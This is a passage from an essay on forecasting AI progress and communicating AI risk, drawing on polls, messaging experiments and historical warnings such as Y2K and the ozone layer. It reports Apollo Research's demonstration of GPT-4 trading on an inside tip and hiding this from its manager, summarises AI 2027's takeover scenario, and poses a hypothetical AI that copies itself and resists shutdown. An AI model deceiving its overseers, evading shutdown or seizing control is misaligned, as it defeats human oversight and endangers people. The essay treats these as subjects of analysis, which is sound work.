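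The record of AI forecasts only partly fits the loop. The loop would predict the repeated underestimates in Steinhardt's contests, but so would a simple speed-up in progress. In July 2026 Metaculus still forecast the Riemann proof for the 2040s. By the week before the announcement the forecast had moved to 2035, so forecasters had learned something from that autumn's results, though not nearly enough.

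Traders in one market treated the Riemann proof as new information, and may have overreacted to it. They had put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, before 2028 at 5%. Within about a week they put it above 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% had been too low. A consistent forecaster who starts at 5% should see at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 50%, so at least one of the two prices was probably a mistake.

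A forecaster can also be confidently doubtful without misremembering anything. Shortly before the announcement, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day period. It answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". After learning the result, it concluded that its biggest mistake was not asking itself why anyone would pose the question.

Researchers could test the loop directly using the LEAP panel's written forecasts about the Millennium problems. They could ask the panellists now to recall their forecasts without looking them up, and then collect new forecasts about problems that are still open. If the loop is real, the panellists whose remembered forecasts have shifted most towards the outcome should have changed their forecasting least.

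## Warning people before the evidence arrives

Most people have never put a date or a probability on anything AI might do, so we can't score them as we can the LEAP panellists. But pollsters have asked how they feel about AI, and most Americans are uneasy. In an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

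Answers to such questions depend on the wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that all recruited people at random. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the gap varied. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good.

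In 2021, 37% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that most of the rise since then among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, around the release of ChatGPT. The much larger advances that followed have added little to their concern, though under-30s have kept growing more worried. Overall opinion also changed little in the autumn of 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in March.

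### Belief, priority and action

In the same September poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but the poll doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance could reasonably be very concerned about it.

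The figure was lower when people were asked how large the risk is. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs. "High" could mean 5% to one person and 60% to another, but the two polls suggest that many people think extinction is fairly unlikely and still worry about it, as many of the sceptics did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment.

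People who are worried about AI still put other things first. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, and 84% said the same of the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, but it was almost level with abortion and gun policy, which few people would say Americans ignore.

It is harder to tell what people would do or give up. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, and they also want things that conflict with slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does, and that very few want to stop it completely. YouGov, which ran that poll, uses a panel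 that anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. When Quinnipiac asked about a temporary halt, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Voters seem ready to punish politicians over data centres. In Pew's survey, 61% disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, while 8% liked such leaders. Voters may be objecting more to electricity bills and noise than to superintelligence.

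Most Americans, then, seem to differ from those issuing warnings more in how much priority they give the issue than in how much it concerns them. A campaign that only makes people more anxious would add to a concern most of them already have. The polls don't measure whether people act on that concern.

### What experiments on warnings have found

The *Nature* editorial that Price answered made the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all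 the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

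A large distraction effect on readers therefore looks unlikely. But the complaint is also about how newspapers allocate space and how governments allocate money, which an online survey using five headlines can't settle.

A warning can be harmless in this sense and still fail to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers also cite internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through years of prominent extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots.

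They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first is the weakest because it comes from terror management theory, and 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic findings in a project called Many Labs 4. The ranking of messages could still be right even if that explanation is wrong.

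Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which message would get people to act, not which would give them accurate beliefs. They hope that public concern about everyday harms will create demand for all kinds of regulation. It might, but someone who joins a campaign over jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would stop people from losing control of a superintelligence.

Longer exposure to the argument can have a larger effect, though the evidence is weaker. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after the Harvard event. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people moved up by one range. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and the speaker was a co-author. Newcomers' confidence in their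 estimates also rose the most, after one evening with one advocate. The second survey came straight after the event, so we don't know whether these changes lasted.

The best recent experiments on making a remote danger feel close were about topics other than AI risk. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a future event happens to them. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, those who used the system on the main topic wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, the topic was a cyberattack on satellites.

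| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

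The stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed people's views on policy much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding is more politically divisive. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the topic. AI risk may be changing from a topic like satellites to one like science funding, since 54% of voters who back Democrats and 34% of those who back Republicans now call AI very important to their vote.

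### Matching the method to the difficulty

When Carlsmith first tried to picture an AI catastrophe, he came up with only nano-bots and whirling knives. A detailed scenario gives people something more concrete to picture. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control of it. Readers who disagree can point to the month where they think the story goes wrong, which is hard to do with a general warning.

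The title names 2027, the year the authors thought most likely when they published it, but their median dates were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but they are still 80% sure it will be a different one. Readers who remember only the title will think the authors promised 2027. A writer can limit the damage by stating which steps the warning depends on and which are there to make the story readable.

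Live demonstrations are meant for people who think an AI would never misbehave. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the testing organisation Apollo Research showed GPT-4 working as a trader in a simulated firm. It received an inside tip, traded on it and hid this from its manager. This gave viewers a concrete example to remember, but a demonstration doesn't show how often something happens. If a system misbehaves in one run out of 100, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of recording at least one case, and the recording will look the same as if it happened every time. Demonstrators should therefore report how many runs they did and what they told the system to do. They also can't demonstrate abilities that no AI has yet, which are the ones people most need warning about.

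The COVID-19 experiments suggest describing exponential growth by its doubling time. At METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. It would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in 22 months, or in about three and a half years if the doubling time went back to seven months. Someone who sees both dates knows to watch the doubling time, but still has to judge whether the trend will continue.

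Another problem is that people on both sides can claim afterwards to have been right. Dated forecasts with probabilities address this. Matt Schwartz could have lost his bet because it had a date, unlike Yudkowsky's prediction of a Riemann proof. Others can check a warning such as "10% by 2028 and 30% by 2032" against many similar forecasts. But people tend to hear 30% as a prediction that the event will happen, and to count it as a mistake when it doesn't.

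### Agreeing in advance what would count

Besides making a forecast, people can write down which evidence would change their mind, by how much, and how they would then act. A forecast alone doesn't commit them to any action, and writing down these conditions makes it harder to add a new one once the evidence appears.

Suppose a legislator opposes compulsory safety tests for new AI systems because of their cost. She decides they would be worth it if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century were above 5%. She would be worried by an AI that could copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. She thinks there is a 25% chance that an independent evaluator will report this capability by the end of 2028.

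In her first draft, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% today and 10% if the capability appears. These numbers contradict each other, because the 25% chance that the capability appears already contributes 25% of 10%, or 2.5%. She keeps the 10% and uses 2% for the case in which the capability doesn't appear, so today's figure has to be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

| Item | What she writes down |
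|---|---|
| Credence today | 4% |
| Evidence | A named evaluator reports, by 31 December 2028, that an AI can copy itself and survive a shutdown attempt |
| Who decides | The evaluator, even if the developer disputes the test |
| If the evaluator reports it | Credence rises to 10%, and she introduces a bill for compulsory tests within a month |
| If the evaluator tests for it and doesn't find it | Credence falls to 2%, and she spends her time on other issues |

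A colleague who fears AI much more could sign the same agreement with different numbers, such as 30% today, 60% if the capability appears and 20% if it doesn't. The two would still disagree about how great the danger is, but they would agree on what counts as evidence for or against it.

The row about who decides matters as much as the numbers. LEAP's question on the Millennium problems could resolve as "No" even after AI had solved two of them, because it relied on reports from the Clay Institute. Similarly, if no evaluator gets access to the newest systems, no report will appear, and the legislator would be wrong to feel reassured by its absence.

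Her plan also has a timing problem. If the bill took 18 months to become law and AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double five times before it passed, a 32-fold increase. She would do better to draft the bill now and have it take effect when the evaluator reports. If even that would be too late, she needs an earlier sign.

AI companies have made agreements of this kind with themselves in their safety frameworks, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards they would then adopt. But a company that writes its own conditions also judges whether its models meet them, and can rewrite them when they become expensive. Few people trust the companies to do this fairly. Only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, which also makes those leaders poor messengers for a warning.

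### False alarms and vivid stories

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 looks feeble now, and people who dismiss newer warnings can point to it. Waiting nine months as a precaution did little harm, but the announcement made the company somewhat less credible.

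The harm from false alarms is clearest for tornadoes, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. This is consistent with people ignoring warnings after false alarms, though the areas may have differed in other ways.

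Anyone who warns about unlikely disasters will raise false alarms, however good their judgment. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them will happen. If none did, someone who had issued ten warnings without probabilities would look like a crank. Stating the probability may help. In experiments by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to treat roads against ice. Those given both advice and the probability of freezing made better decisions and followed the advice more often than those given only advice.

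Vividness is harmful when it persuades people of more than the evidence supports. The As-If Machine can depict a danger whether or not it is real. Ashkinaze and colleagues show other researchers how to set it up using a scenario in which gravity stops working. A campaigner could use the same tool to make an AI takeover feel close, and an AI company could use it to make people feel the loss of a cure that regulation had delayed. Such a story can help people understand what an event would be like, but it should come with an estimate of the event's likelihood from someone who would also have published a low estimate.

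### When prevention hides the danger

People who give a warning in time may never be able to show that it was right. If others act on it and nothing happens, the danger can look exaggerated. This is known as the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the repairs had been a waste of money.

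The Y2K bug was real. Engineers found it in working systems when they set the clocks forward, and it did harm where they missed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

Critics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries that did much less to prepare for the Y2K bug, including Italy and Russia, also had few problems. If the bug had been as dangerous as the worst predictions claimed, those countries should have suffered badly. Defenders of the preparations reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for richer customers. That explains some of this, but probably not all. The repairs prevented many failures, but a good part of the money probably went on faults that people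 could have fixed cheaply after they appeared.

The evidence on the ozone layer is much stronger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. The amount of chlorine from these gases in the upper atmosphere has since declined, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Paul Newman, a NASA scientist, and his colleagues simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065.

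No one can observe that world, but scientists understand the chemistry and have measured each step of it. The only evidence about Y2K is a rough comparison between countries that differed in many other ways.

The Montreal Protocol also set up a way to respond to future evidence. When it was signed, scientists were still working out what had caused the Antarctic ozone loss, and it only required countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it required governments to review the science at least every four years, starting in 1990, and that year they agreed to stop production altogether.

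The absence of a disaster proves little by itself, because we would expect it whether the precautions had worked or there had never been any danger. Someone who says that AI safety work prevented a disaster therefore needs other evidence. The closest equivalent to the Y2K engineers' clock tests would be a public record of the dangerous behaviour that developers found in their systems before release, what they changed, and whether the behaviour then stopped. If developers searched hard and found almost nothing, that would support the people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

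### Blame after the event

When investigators look for the people who ignored a warning before a disaster, they already know which warning mattered. In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers intercepted a message in which the Japanese government asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, the message looked like a plan for bombing the fleet. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed in 1962 how many other signals had surrounded it, including Japanese requests for reports on ships in other ports and signs of an attack on the Soviet Union or South-East Asia. The Honolulu message was unusually detailed, so analysts might still have done more with it, but they had to pick it out from the others without knowing which would turn out to matter.

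In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects legal judgments. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood, and 24% said it should. They told others that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent.

People can still be to blame for ignoring warnings. Suppose an AI company receives 200 equally serious internal warnings in a year, investigating each would cost $5 million, and one turns out to have predicted a disaster. Since nothing distinguished that warning from the others, investigators should ask whether the company ought to have investigated all 200, at a cost of $1 billion, rather than why it ignored that one. If the disaster was likely to cost $20 billion and investigating would have prevented it, the company was wrong to ignore the warnings, even before anything happened.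 Keeping every warning on file, including those that came to nothing, would let investigators make this calculation.

Hindsight can also give people too much credit for their warnings. In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy, and a technician named Giampaolo Giuliani warned that a large one was coming. Officials reassured the public. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people, and newspapers around the world reported that the authorities had silenced the man who predicted it. But he had reportedly told the mayor of Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres away, that the earthquake would hit there, a week earlier than it actually hit L'Aquila. If people in Sulmona had moved to L'Aquila for safety, his warning would have put them in danger. A court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over their reassurances, and an appeal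 court cleared the scientists in 2014.
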